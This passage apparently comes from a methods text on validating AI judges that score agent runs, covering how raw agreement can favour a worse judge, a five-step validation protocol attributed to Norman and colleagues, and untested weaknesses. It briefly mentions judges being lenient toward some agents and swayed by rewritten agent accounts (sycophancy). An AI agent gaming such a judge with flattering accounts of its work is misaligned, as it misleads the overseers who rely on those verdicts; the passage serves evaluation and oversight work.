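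When reviewers have to choose a label for ambiguous runs, measuring agreement with a reviewer can lead a team to choose the worse judge. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs are clear and 20 are ambiguous, and that reviewers split evenly on the ambiguous ones. A judge that gets every clear run right would agree with a reviewer on about 90 runs. A judge that gets five clear runs wrong but has learned to match that reviewer's choices on the ambiguous runs would agree on 95.

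Letting reviewers mark both verdicts as acceptable on ambiguous runs would avoid this, because those runs would not help or hurt either judge. The team should report how many runs got that label. If many did, the team should probably rewrite the policy or the rubric before testing more judges.

### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Few teams will do all of this for every judge. Norman and colleagues propose a shorter list of checks, the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol:

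1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far it favours one position.
3. Run the judge at least three times at its least random setting, without reusing stored answers, and report how often the verdicts match.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
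5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks require few resources and would expose many poor judges. Repeating the runs measures the noise that worries pre-training researchers, and adding a benchmark with correct answers would catch a judge that does well only on matters of taste. The limit on position bias is loose, though. Under Norman and colleagues' definition, a judge could choose the first answer almost 60% of the time and still pass.

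The second and fifth checks don't apply to a judge that scores one run at a time. A comparable check would be to reorder the criteria in the judge's rubric and count how many verdicts change.

Most of the objections in the table remain unanswered. A kappa calculated over all agents can hide a judge's leniency towards one of them. The protocol includes no comparison of judges and agents by model family, no rewrites of an agent's account and no test of what happens under training. Norman and colleagues also collected all their data within five weeks, and the data are English text with no agent runs.

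The sycophancy test is probably the easiest to add, because a team can reuse its existing labels and only has to do the rewriting and collect a second set of verdicts.
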